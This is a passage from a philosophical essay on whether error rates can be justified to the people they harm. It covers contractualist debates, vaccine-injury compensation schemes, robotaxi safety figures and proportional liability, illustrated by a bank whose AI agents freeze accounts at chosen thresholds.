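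In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi also compared almost 500 potential jurors with a sample of state judges. The judges had fewer false beliefs about risk and were less inclined to think that only zero risk is acceptable. In a later experiment, in *Punitive Damages*, he again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial.

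In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied to *Corporate Risk Analysis* that its finding about sound analyses should surprise nobody, given the public anger over Ford and the $11 change. The legal scholar Neil Vidmar raised more serious doubts about the method in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004), which criticised a book of jury experiments, including Viscusi's. Exxon had paid for much of the research while it was fighting a $5.3 billion award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Vidmar still judged the experiments on their merits. He objected that the scenarios were very short, heavily favoured the injured side and left out parts of real trials, such as the defendant's arguments and its own proposals about damages.

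Those criticisms make it unsafe to predict real verdicts from Viscusi's results. They weaken the comparison between his scenarios less, unless the versions with an analysis were also more slanted against the company. At the least, many people's first reaction to a company that has put a price on a risk is to think worse of it.

On Simons's account, that reaction is a mistake. Suppose two companies sell identical cars with the same risks, but only one has estimated the deaths. The estimate gives that company statistical knowledge, but the people in its cars are in no more danger, and it has at least tried to find out what risks it was imposing. The company is in Agatha's position if its analysis was sound, and in Bertha's if it undervalued the victims. The analysis doesn't put it in Clara's position, because it still has no particular victim in mind. Viscusi suspects that jurors compare the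 $0.50 cost of a part with the death of one identified child, when they should compare the cost for all the vehicles with all the deaths the part would prevent.

The right comparison, between total cost and lives saved, would not always favour the company. Across a hypothetical million minivans, the better latch would have cost $600,000 in total, so it would have been worth fitting if it saved a single life. Chrysler had to argue that the old latch posed no significant risk, and a jury could reasonably have rejected that argument without being biased against cost-benefit analysis.

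Jurors may also have good reason to distrust some of these documents. The lawyers for the boy's family claimed that Chrysler had weighed the bad publicity and lost sales from admitting the problem against the cost of lawsuits if it kept quiet. If so, the company had counted only its own losses, as Elkan's imaginary bank did when it put the harm to a stranded customer at $20. A memo like that is evidence of contempt for the victims, and Simons can agree that it makes the company more culpable. But jurors would be wrong to treat every analysis like that memo. Viscusi doesn't think an analysis clears a company, since the company may still make a bad decision, and he wants courts to judge the decision.

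The bank could react the same way. A lawyer who has read about these verdicts might advise the manager not to draw up a table of wrong freezes, because it would look terrible in court. The agents would still freeze the same accounts, but the bank would lose its best way to notice that threshold B exists. The fear is also out of proportion to the danger. Vidmar and a colleague found that Florida's state courts made about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of them, fewer than two a year, concerned defective products.

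## Whether an error rate can be justified to the people it falls on

A policy can do more good than harm overall and still be hard to defend to the woman who missed her rent, because the frauds it stopped may have saved only other people's money. Contractualism is a moral theory built around complaints like hers. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People may object only on their own behalf, and an objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

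In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones, a worker in a television transmitter room, is getting painful electric shocks. The station can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, and a utilitarian might conclude that their combined annoyance outweighs his pain. But a contractualist would interrupt the match, because no single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his.

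Jones is already in pain, whereas most policies only create a chance of harm. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes Fried's remark in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) that even someone who fires a gun at another person's head is not certain to hurt them, since the gun could misfire. Contractualists therefore need a way to measure objections to risks, and they disagree about when to measure them.

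### Before the outcome or after it

On the *ex ante* reading, people object to the prospects a policy gives them beforehand, so a 1% chance of a harm counts a hundredth as much as the harm itself. On the *ex post* reading, the objection comes from whoever ends up harmed, and it counts in full as long as we can foresee that someone will be, even if nobody knows who.

To apply both readings to the bank, suppose that each fraud robs one of the bank's honest customers and that all these customers face the same risks.

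| Yearly risk for each honest customer | No agents | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong freeze | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Loss to fraud | 2.04% | 0.20% | 0.61% |

On the ex ante reading, threshold A is easy to defend over having no agents. Each customer accepts a 1% risk of a freeze and avoids a 1.84% risk of fraud, which is worthwhile unless a freeze is nearly twice as bad as fraud. A is harder to defend over B, because the extra 0.8% risk of a freeze removes only a 0.41% risk of fraud. A customer should prefer A to B only if fraud is at least 1.96 times as bad as a freeze.

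That is the same exchange rate the manager got by comparing totals. When everyone shares the risks and benefits equally, the threshold that is best for each customer is also the one that minimizes total losses. The two thresholds can differ if the frauds mostly rob customers of other banks, because the honest account holders then bear the risk of a freeze and get little benefit in return.

The ex post reading focuses on the worst freeze of the year. Among 9,800 honest people, someone will probably lose a flat or a job because of a freeze. Among the customers whom fraudsters would rob if the bank had no agents, someone would lose her life savings. If losing one's savings is worse, the bank may use the agents. But choosing between A and B requires comparing the worst freezes that A adds with the worst frauds that B lets through, and the error rates don't contain that information. A manager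 who took this reading seriously would start by letting customers with frozen accounts pay their rent and buy food. This would remove many of the strongest objections without changing any error rate.

### Three vaccines

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) gives the main defence of the ex ante reading. In one of its examples, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

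- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 completely protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom we can already identify by their genes.

The readings differ on the choice between the first two vaccines. We should expect about 1,000 deaths with vaccine 2, and at least one child is practically certain to die. Death is worse than a paralysed leg, so the ex post reading favours vaccine 1, even though that vaccine leaves a million children on crutches.

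Frick thinks this is a mistake and argues from the case of a single child. Rüger illustrates the argument with numbers. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, a girl called Ann has an expected score of 8 with vaccine 1 and 9.99 with vaccine 2. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of each of the million children, and treating one doesn't affect another's prospects. If a child dies, the doctors can truthfully tell her parents that they chose what was best for her on the evidence they had. They couldn't say this to the parents of the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 would leave to die.

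A defender of the ex post reading might question the step from one child to many. They might argue that giving Ann the risky vaccine is a sensible decision, but wrongs her if she dies. The doctors may then give it to one child, since they will probably wrong nobody, but not to a million, since they can be sure of wronging someone. This view is consistent, but it would be hard to explain to Ann's parents why she must lose the use of a leg because so many other children are ill.

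### Justifying every stage

The ex ante reading seems to permit some terrible policies. Suppose a country draws lots and forces a few people to undergo painful medical experiments. If the experiments led to enough cures, everyone might have better prospects with the lottery than without it. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes how Frick and others block this result with a decomposition test. When a policy consists of several voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to everyone at the time people carry it out. The lottery fails this test because, although the draw might be justifiable to everyone, strapping an unwilling person to the table is not.

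Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, applies the test to a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Only one plane in four survived its missions. Someone proposed loading half the planes with extra bombs in place of the fuel for the return journey, so that half the pilots, chosen by lot, would certainly die and the rest could stay at home. The plan would have doubled every pilot's chance of survival, from 25% to 50%, but the base rejected it. Anatol Rapoport, who told the story, could not vouch for it, but it is still a good illustration because after the draw the commanders would have had to order particular men to their deaths.

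The bank's weekend freeze plainly fails the test, even though customers might all have agreed in January to do without weekend staff in return for slightly lower fees. By Friday afternoon, the bank has accepted one woman's payslips and knows that she is honest. She can object that she can't get at her money until Monday, while paying somebody to unlock it would cost each of the other customers a few pennies at most.

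Justification is more difficult at the moment of the freeze. Suppose an account scores between the two thresholds, where 66% of holders are honest, and the agents have spotted a transfer that may be emptying a particular pensioner's savings. The holder faces a 66% chance of a wrong freeze and the pensioner a 34% chance of being robbed, so the freeze is justifiable if her loss would be at least about twice as bad as a wrong freeze would be for the holder.

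Suppose the agents only suspect that someone will use the account to defraud one of the bank's 980,000 customers. Each customer has roughly one chance in 2.9 million of being the victim. A customer's objection to leaving the account open is far weaker than the holder's objection to the freeze, and contractualists do not add the customers' objections together. So they cannot justify the freeze to the holder, even if every customer had good reason to want the policy at the start of the year.

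This result should worry anyone who accepts both the ex ante reading and the decomposition test. Police searches and quarantines also burden a known person, who may be harmless, to make many others slightly safer. The bank can't answer the account holder by saying that he benefited from the same policy while the agents were freezing other people's accounts, because the medical experimenters could say the same to their subject, and the test was meant to rule that out. The bank can reduce the difficulty by holding only the suspicious payment and leaving the rest of the account open, which gives the holder much less to object to.

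Frick thinks that not knowing whom a policy will fail can sometimes help justify it. If a test could find the children whom a vaccine will fail, but would be extremely expensive, he thinks we may go ahead without it. The bank can't easily use this excuse, because ringing every holder before the freeze would take only two or three clerks.

### Twenty-six boxes

Rüger tries to show that the ex ante reading allows harms to different people to be added up, which contractualists wanted to avoid. In the example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must let him shoot either at the last box or at the other 25. Shooting at the last box will kill the person inside. The other boxes have thicker glass that will stop the bullets but shatter, leaving the hostages with permanent scars. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualism clearly requires you to save her, because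 her death outweighs any one person's scars.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so neither you nor the hostages know who is in which. Let life with scars count as 9.5 out of 10, and death as 0. Each hostage's expected score is 9.52 if the villain shoots at the 25 boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the last box. On the ex ante reading, you should now let him kill whoever is in the last box, because there are 25 other hostages. If there were only a few others, shooting at their boxes would give the higher expected score.

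Some people will accept this, since every hostage would have asked for it. Frick describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating. But someone is in the last box throughout, and painting the glass does not make her death easier to bear. Rüger's case seems to me a strong reason not to make the justification depend so heavily on ignorance of who the victim is, particularly when the person deciding can choose how much to know.

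### The luckless and the doomed

Michael Otsuka's cases, which Steuwer retells and extends, distinguish kinds of ignorance. A comet is bringing a deadly germ to America. One way of stopping it will cause Bob Johnson of Florida to lose a leg. Every other way gives each of 40 million Californians a one in 40 million chance of dying.

| Case | What threatens the Californians | Chance that anyone dies |
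|---|---|---|
| Dust | A cloud that kills the one person with a certain gene | 100% |
| Wheel | A random roulette ball that kills exactly one person | 100% |
| Guns | A separate gun for each person, which fires at random | 63% |
| Gas | A gas that will almost certainly do nothing, but may kill everyone | 1 in 40 million |

The expected number of deaths is one in every case. Otsuka thinks we should take Bob's leg in both Dust and Wheel, because a real person would otherwise die. Steuwer agrees about Dust, because the person with the gene is doomed from the moment we release the cloud and can object to certain death, even if nobody can name her. Steuwer would spare Bob's leg in Wheel, because nobody is doomed there and the person the ball hits, though luckless, had an excellent chance of survival.

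Steuwer's distinction depends on whether the victim is already settled, so painting the glass boxes makes no difference. The bank can also measure whether its errors keep falling on the same people. If the agents wrongly freeze the accounts of a new random 1% of honest customers each year, nearly 10% will have had a wrong freeze after ten years. If the agents keep freezing the same people, perhaps because they receive irregular payments from abroad, the figure will stay near 1%. Those people were close to doomed when the manager chose the threshold, and it would be misleading to tell them that they had run the same small risk as everybody else.

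Steuwer argues that where the ball lands can be random even if physics has already determined it, because chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Facts about people and their choices don't determine who will die in next year's car crashes, even if facts about every particle do.

Gas is a problem for the ex post reading. If we discount the worst-off person's objection by the chance that anyone will be harmed, the objection has almost no weight in Gas, even though the expected loss of life is the same as in Wheel. If we instead add up all 40 million tiny objections, it is hard to see why the football fans should not be allowed to add up theirs against Jones.

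Steuwer also imagines a chemical that would save every Californian from losing a little finger but expose each of them to the same one in 40 million risk of death. If the whole state uses it, there is a 63% chance that someone will die. If only Santa Barbara County uses it, with about 450,000 people, the chance is slightly over 1%. On the ex post reading, it could therefore be impermissible for the state to use the chemical but permissible for each county to use it, though every resident would face the same risk either way.

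### Must we ground the planes?

Critics more often complain that the ex post reading would forbid ordinary activities. If planes fly for long enough, debris will injure somebody on the ground. That person's injury is worse than any one passenger's loss of a convenient journey, so the injured person could apparently reject air travel. The same reasoning could also rule out building sites and most roads.

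Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends a narrower version of the ex post reading, in which a remote risk counts in full only if it makes an injury foreseeable. This happens roughly when n people each face a risk of 1 in n. Compensation can also weaken the victim's objection. Where the harm is death and the benefit is only convenience, Endörfer accepts that we may have to give up the activity, or at least stop routing planes over people's homes.

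Suikkanen proposes a hybrid view that would forbid less. People object after the event, with their injuries counted in full, but they can also object to the risks they faced beforehand. A child who dies after taking vaccine 2 can object to her death and to having faced a 0.1% risk, while a child on crutches after taking vaccine 1 can object to the paralysis and to having faced it with certainty. If the objection to risk is weighty enough, vaccine 2 is easier to justify.

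This proposal's weakness is the phrase "weighty enough". Suikkanen points out that for any plausible view about when to favour the larger group, some way of weighting risks will produce it. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but the weights then depend on the answer, so the theory can't help a manager who doesn't yet know whether to choose A or B. Frick has a similar problem. He concedes that his theory favours one trapped miner too strongly when a costly rescue means forgoing safety measures that would save about twenty others, and he brings in people's general welfare to correct it. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post reading could use the same correction, and that a theory that often needs it has little value on its own.

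Others would not use contractualism for public policy. In *Trading off Lives and Livelihoods*, Bognar argues that it should not be used to weigh deaths against economic and social harm in a public health emergency. Governments have traditionally relied on cost-benefit analysis in such cases.

### A robotaxi fleet that kills fewer people

In a hypothetical city of a million people, human drivers kill 100 people a year. A fleet of robotaxis replaces them and kills 20, five of whom would have died under human drivers too. The fleet has therefore saved 95 people and killed 15 who would otherwise have lived.

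If the risk is even, the ex ante reading clearly supports the fleet, because everyone's yearly risk of death falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, including that of the 15. On the ex post reading, some people die with the fleet and others die without it, so the strongest objections on each side are equal. Scanlon thinks the number of people on each side may then break the tie, although some contractualists disagree. Endörfer uses this argument to explain why ambulances may run red lights if they kill one person and save two. The same argument supports the robotaxis, which kill 15 people and save 95.

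The risk may be uneven, however. Suppose 100,000 of the residents cycle, and cyclists' deaths rise from 8 to 12 while other residents' deaths fall from 92 to 8. Each cyclist's risk rises by 4 in 100,000, and each other resident's falls by about 9 in 100,000. If the only alternative is to bring back human drivers, the other residents have the stronger objection. But if slowing down near cycle lanes would prevent the extra deaths, a cyclist could reasonably reject a fleet that didn't do so. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer cites, holds that people may reject a risk whenever a lower one would bring a similar benefit. A company can't meet that objection by pointing out that its cars are safer than human drivers.

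Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has published its own comparisons with human drivers. A 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025. They took the company's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal safety regulator, and estimated the human crash rate in the same cities from police and mileage data. Compared with that estimate, the robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

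The company had an interest in the result, though it used crash reports that outsiders can check. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so one would expect less than one death over that distance even with ordinary drivers. The record is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people, but it doesn't establish the fall from 100 deaths to 20 in the example.

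### What the ex ante reading owes an injured farmer

Nobody can say which of the 20 people would have lived without the fleet, so a company that wanted to compensate the 15 would have to pay all 20 families. Whether it owes them anything is a test for both readings. Endörfer examines it through Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for it. The airlines could adopt either of two schemes:

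- pay $500,000 to each person the debris injures, or
- pay everyone under the flight paths $0.50 and give the injured nothing more.

Before anyone is injured, both schemes have an expected value of $0.50 per person. If the airlines raised the payment to $1, someone who cared only about expected value would prefer the small certain sum. So on the ex ante reading, Jeb has no ground for rejecting a scheme under which he loses an arm and receives $1. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection. The ex post reading avoids it because Jeb's complaint is about the injury, and only a large payment after the injury can answer that complaint.

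Most people would prefer the insurance because they are averse to risk. Endörfer answers that they would give it up for a large enough guaranteed payment, and suggests $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the injured in full would cost an expected $5 million, so whoever had to fund the payments could reasonably object. But a top-up of a few dollars might satisfy many people, and then the original problem returns.

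Another reply is that we have a duty to help Jeb whatever the scheme promised. Endörfer poses a dilemma for this reply. If the duty covers only emergency care, the theory is still callous. If it is as generous as full compensation, it would also answer Jeb's objection on the ex post reading. That reading could then permit air travel too, and the ex ante reading would lose its main advantage. The generous duty still looks like the better choice for a defender of the ex ante reading, because it would explain why Jeb should get the money even if that advantage is lost.

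The decomposition test can supply the explanation. Refusing to pay Jeb is a separate act, which the airlines carry out when they know who he is and what he has lost. Paying ten injured people a total of $5 million would take five cents from each of 100 million passengers. No passenger's objection to paying five cents is nearly as strong as Jeb's objection to going unpaid. The airlines can't answer that he had good reason beforehand to take the dollar, just as the experimenters couldn't answer that their subject had good reason to welcome the lottery. A drawback of this reply is that it gives the person who was actually harmed much of the consideration he would receive on the ex post reading. It also wouldn't cover someone who knowingly sold his right to compensation, though Jeb signed no such agreement.

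If a wrong freeze costs an honest customer $200 on average, full compensation at threshold A would cost $1.96 million a year, or $2 for each honest customer. A bank that preferred to pay in advance could credit everyone with $2 in January and refuse to pay more when the woman rang about her rent. Paying after each wrong freeze would also give the manager a reason to reconsider threshold B, where full compensation would cost $392,000.

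Compensation can't justify every way of treating people. Endörfer imagines a principle that lets people point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as they pay for the damage. The stranger can reject that principle because of how it lets people treat her, however much they pay. Similarly, paying a customer doesn't entitle the bank to keep her locked out of her account when it knows she is honest. No payment can compensate the dead, so the case for the robotaxis has to rest mainly on the lives they save.

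### How vaccine-injury schemes pay

Governments have run schemes of this kind for decades. Vaccines protect almost everyone who takes them and seriously injure a very small number, often with nobody at fault. The United States set up its National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had begun to drive manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the compensation, so the people who benefit from vaccination share the cost of its injuries.

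An injured person files a petition with the Court of Federal Claims, usually within three years of the first symptom. Government doctors review the medical records. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Otherwise the petitioner has to prove the link. A court official called a special master then decides the claim, unless the two sides settle.

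The vaccine injury fund covers medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It normally pays the petitioner's lawyers even if a reasonable claim fails. Between its opening in 1988 and 2025, it compensated about 12,000 people and paid out more than $5 billion. The agency that runs it counts roughly one compensated claim for every million doses distributed in recent years. Many of these claims were settled without the government accepting that the vaccine was to blame, so the figure is not a rate of proven injuries.

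A scheme's details determine whether it answers the victims' objections. Congress set the $250,000 limit in 1986, and prices have nearly tripled since. Britain's scheme paid a flat £120,000 in 2025, but only to people with at least 60% disablement. Americans injured by Covid vaccines had to use a separate programme, which had a one-year deadline and paid nothing for pain and suffering. By the middle of 2025 it had paid a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims. Some of the rest were surely unfounded, and many were still awaiting a decision, but a government could hardly cite that programme to show that it had made the risk acceptable to the people who were injured.

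The bank has an easier job than a vaccine court, because it knows whose accounts the agents froze and does not have to work out what caused the freeze. It could pay customers when it clears them, without waiting for a claim. It would also need to check a sample of the accounts that stay frozen, since the 7,800 honest customers who never win an appeal would otherwise get nothing.

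## From responsibility for the rate to responsibility for each error

A bank can pay for its wrong freezes without admitting that anybody there was to blame for them. The manager who chose threshold A might tell the woman who could not pay her rent, "I chose an error rate and I can defend it, but I did not choose to freeze your account." She could answer with a short argument:

1. The manager chose threshold A knowing that the agents would wrongly freeze about 9,800 people's accounts.
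2. People are responsible for the avoidable effects that they knowingly bring about.
3. The 9,800 wrong freezes are nothing over and above the individual freezes.
4. So the manager is responsible for each freeze, including hers.

The manager can hardly deny the first premise, having had the table of outcomes. But the second premise depends on what counts as avoidable, and the third depends on whether someone can be responsible for a total without being responsible for everything in it.

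### Which errors were avoidable

In one sense the manager could have avoided every wrong freeze by switching the agents off. But that would have let 20,000 frauds go ahead, and few people would say the manager should have done it. The premise is plausible only if "avoidable" means avoidable by a policy the manager should have adopted instead.

Suppose threshold B was the best policy the bank could permissibly have used, and the manager had no good reason to prefer A. Under B the agents would still have wrongly frozen 1,960 accounts. The other 7,840 wrong freezes under A are excess errors, like the three extra injuries at Bertha's tunnel.

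If threshold B would also have frozen a customer's account, the manager's disregard for customers isn't the reason she lost access to her money. She might object that the manager never chose B and so shouldn't be able to use it as an excuse. But suppose a cyclist falls off the kerb directly in front of a speeding driver, who would have hit her just as hard at the legal speed. We can blame him for speeding and take away his licence, but we can't say that she is dead because he was speeding. Similarly, the manager's disregard is a fault whoever suffers, and the customer can still resent it.

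The number of excess errors depends on what we compare A with. If clerks could have cleared 1,500 of B's 1,960 victims by ringing them first, the best policy would have produced only 460 wrong freezes, and 9,340 of A's would be excess. If A was the best policy, none of them are. So a bank can't count its excess errors until it has decided which policy it should have used.

### Finding the people who would have been spared

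When A and B are two cut-offs on the same fixed score, the bank can work out exactly who the excess victims are. Anyone who scores high enough for B also scores high enough for A. Once a customer has shown that she is honest, a clerk only needs to check whether her score lies between the two cut-offs. If it does, she is an excess victim, because she would not have been affected under B. If the 2,000 customers who win their appeals are typical, about 1,600 of them are excess victims.

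Timing can complicate this. Suppose the woman's score falls between the thresholds in March, but an inheritance in June would have pushed it above B. Choosing A caused her to miss her rent in March, but B would also have frozen her account by the end of the year. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* takes two epidemiological terms from Greenland and Robins that describe such cases. An etiologic case is someone whose illness the exposure helped to cause, and an excess case is someone who would otherwise have stayed well until the end of the study. The woman is an etiologic case, but she is an excess case only if we count by the month rather than by the year, as she would surely want us to.

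The scores help less if the better policy was a different model. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that misdiagnoses 10% of its cancer screenings and would misdiagnose 5% with an AI tool. Machines and doctors make different mistakes, so doctors would probably have correctly diagnosed most of the patients the tool gets wrong. For every 1,000 screenings, the tool might spare nearly 100 people a misdiagnosis and harm nearly 50 others.

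The same could happen at the bank. Suppose the alternative to A was another vendor's model, which would also have wrongly frozen the accounts of 0.2% of honest customers. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the other model would have frozen the accounts of only about 20 of A's 9,800 victims. The remaining 9,780 could truthfully say that the other model would have spared them. But it would have frozen the accounts of about 1,940 customers whom A left alone, so the number of excess errors is still 7,840.

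The manager is to blame for accepting 7,840 more wrong freezes than necessary, not for 9,780 freezes. If two models are equally good and the manager tosses a coin to choose between them, every victim of the chosen model can say that the other would have spared her, but nobody has a complaint about the toss. When the alternative is a different model, the 7,840 is a difference between two totals, and there may be no particular people who account for it.

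Somebody could still ask how likely it is that a given victim would have escaped. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, discusses this problem in a comment on a South Korean case about smoking. The court had held that statistics about smokers could not show what caused one man's lung cancer. Broadbent replies that they can at least set a minimum. If smokers are RR times as likely to get the disease as similar non-smokers, and smoking really is the reason, then

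probability that smoking caused this smoker's cancer ≥ 1 − 1/RR.

When smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer is at least 95%. It may be higher, because smoking can be the actual cause even in someone whose genes would have given him the disease anyway. At the bank, honest customers are five times as likely to have their accounts wrongly frozen under A as under B, so the probability that A caused a particular wrong freeze is at least 80%.

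The figure is exactly 80% only under two conditions that *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) sets out. First, the people who face the two policies must not differ in other ways, which holds here because we are comparing the policies for the same customers. Second, nobody would escape the error under A but suffer it under B, a condition called monotonicity. Policies that differ only in their cut-off on the same score meet this second condition, but policies that use different models usually don't.

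Some AI agents add a further difficulty because they can reach different decisions on the same file. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) handles this by giving each person a chance of the outcome instead of a fixed result, and it adapts monotonicity to require only that nobody's chance is lower with the exposure than without it. Suppose the agents would freeze a customer's account in half of runs under A and in a tenth under B. The bank can estimate both chances by running her file a thousand times under each, but it can't find out what would have happened on the one occasion in March if the manager had chosen B, and there may be no answer.

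| What the better policy would have been | Can the bank say who would have escaped? | Chance for a given victim |
|---|---|---|
| A higher cut-off on the same fixed score | Yes, if it kept the scores | 0% or 100% |
| The same, but the bank deleted the scores | No | 80% |
| A different model | Only by running the old files through it | At least 80% on average |
| Agents whose decisions vary from run to run | No | At least 80% on average |

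Selbst finds no obvious principled way to tell whether a tool's excessive error rate caused an injury or whether the injury would have happened even with an acceptable tool. That conclusion is too pessimistic when the score is fixed and the records are good. The question also gives the bank a reason to keep the scores and a copy of any model it considered and rejected.

### Proportional liability

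Courts have met the same problem with toxic chemicals. If a factory's waste raises the number of cancers in a town from 20 to 100, the factory is responsible for 80 of them, but doctors may be unable to tell which 80. The Restatement's commentary, in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, explains that group studies cannot identify whose disease came from the chemical. Courts have therefore reasoned that when exposure more than doubles a risk, it is more likely than not to have caused the disease of an exposed patient similar to those studied, so a jury can find in the patient's favour.

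Applied mechanically, this rule would make the bank pay all 9,800 victims in full, since 80% is more than half, and 1,960 of those payments would be too many. A threshold that wrongly froze 0.39% of honest customers would produce 1,862 more wrong freezes than B, but the bank would pay nobody because the risk would not quite have doubled. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (1983) warns that such cut-offs can give people bad incentives. The commentary itself opposes a strict doubling requirement, because other evidence about a patient can raise or lower the probability.

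In *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg (1984) proposed the main alternative, that manufacturers of toxic agents should pay for the proportion of all injuries that their products cause. Under this rule, if a wrong freeze costs a customer $200, the bank would pay each of the 9,800 victims 80% of that, or $160. The total, $1,568,000, equals the loss from the 7,840 excess errors.

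Rosenberg's rule works well for money, which we can divide, but it is harder to apply to blame. Even if there is an 80% chance that a victim would have escaped, she has either suffered an excess error or she has not (leaving aside agents that vary from run to run), and nobody should scale an apology to that probability. The manager can accept blame for 7,840 freezes and admit that the bank does not know whether hers was one of them.

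### Does responsibility for a total cover its members?

The premise that the 9,800 freezes are nothing more than the individual ones is true of the freezes themselves, since removing every individual freeze would leave nothing. But it doesn't follow that everything true of the total is true of each freeze. The manager knew that about 9,800 honest people would lose access to their money without knowing that this woman would be one of them.

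Someone responsible for a rate of harm is sometimes clearly responsible for each harm too. A man pours poison into a village well, expecting about ten of the 200 villagers to drink from it before someone notices. He doesn't know or care which ten. When ten people fall ill, he is responsible for each illness, not just for the 5% rate.

In other cases, being responsible for the rate does not make someone responsible for each instance. A mayor builds 1,000 family homes, knowing that about 300 more children will be born in the town over the next few years. She is responsible for the increase and ought to build a school, but she isn't responsible for the birth of Tom, whose parents decided to have him. The factory is a different kind of exception. It is responsible for 80 extra cancers, but we can't say of any one patient that it is responsible for his illness.

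The bank resembles the well more than the new homes, because Tom's parents made a free decision, whereas the agents followed the threshold they were given (whether AI agents can create a responsibility gap is a separate question). When A and B are cut-offs on one score, the exception for the factory does not apply either, because each excess error can be identified. If the alternative is a different model, the bank is more like the factory, and the manager's blame for 7,840 errors may not extend to any individual freeze.

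Someone might reply that the poisoner is a bad comparison because he had no excuse. A water company that adds chlorine to the same well, saving fifty lives a year and giving one person a rash, doesn't seem guilty of anything. But the company still caused the rash, and the person who has it can reasonably ask why the company uses chlorine. The justification removes the blame for all the rashes together, and the company is as responsible for each rash as it is for the total.

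### Who may complain

So far the argument has assumed that the people with a complaint are those whose accounts the agents froze. But perhaps everyone whom the manager exposed to the extra risk has a complaint, or perhaps nobody does, because the extra risk to each of them was so small. Lawyers have debated a similar question since the American case of *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard pushed a passenger to help him onto a moving train. The passenger dropped a package, which turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing far away on the platform. Judge Cardozo ruled that even if the guard had been careless towards the passenger, he had not wronged Palsgraf.

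Lewinsohn (2024), in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*, compares three rules about whom a careless person wrongs:

- **Naïve:** only those people whom he should have realised he was putting at unreasonable risk.
- **Danger Zone:** everyone who turns out to have a certain property, such as being in a particular building at noon, if he should have realised that he was creating an unreasonable risk of harming someone or other with that property.
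- **Andrews' Rule:** everybody, wherever they are. The name comes from the judge who disagreed with Cardozo.

Naïve fails when a large risk is spread over many people, although it sounds like common sense. In Lewinsohn's example, a man spills something on the marble stairs of Grand Central Station and leaves it there because missing his early train could end his marriage. Somebody is quite likely to slip, although any particular New Yorker is very unlikely to. Under Naïve, he has wronged nobody, not even the woman who slips and breaks her hip. Yet we would expect him to apologise to her, and we would find her resentment natural.

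The bank case can have the same structure. Suppose that a $100,000 software check would have prevented the 7,840 excess errors. At $200 each, these errors cost customers over $1.5 million, so it was unreasonable to omit the check. But the check would have reduced each customer's expected loss by only $1.60, which is too little to justify spending $100,000 for any one of them. Under Naïve, the manager was therefore careless with the customers as a group but wronged none of them. Lewinsohn points out that R. Jay Wallace's ex ante contractualist theory of rights has the same consequence, since it too is based only on the risk to each person separately.

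The Danger Zone rule, which Lewinsohn attributes to Cardozo, gives a better answer because it covers whoever in fact comes down the stairs. Strictly, the rule is about careless physical injury, and a manager who is practically certain that someone will suffer is not merely careless. But Lewinsohn argues that the same difficulties arise when the harm is nearly certain, so the comparison is still useful.

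For the choice of A over B, the obvious danger zone consists of honest customers whose scores fall between the two thresholds. If the bank uses a one-hour hold and a clerk clears one such customer's account in time, the bank has wronged him without harming him, because he was in the zone. His sister, whose score never rose, has no such complaint. But if the agents freeze accounts immediately, being in the zone is almost the same as being harmed. Lewinsohn does not let the harm itself define the zone, because Helen Palsgraf would then have been inside it. We might have to define it by something earlier, such as receiving irregular transfers, but then many more people could complain.

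Lewinsohn also asks what could justify drawing the line at the edge of the danger zone. The victims' interests alone can't justify it. Suppose two honest customers had the same chance of a wrong freeze in January, and each loses $200 on the same day in March. The agents froze the first customer's account because its score lay between the thresholds. The second customer's account was locked by mistake because of a new fault in the freezing software that no one could have predicted. The two women had the same prospects and the same loss, but only the first can complain about the manager's threshold.

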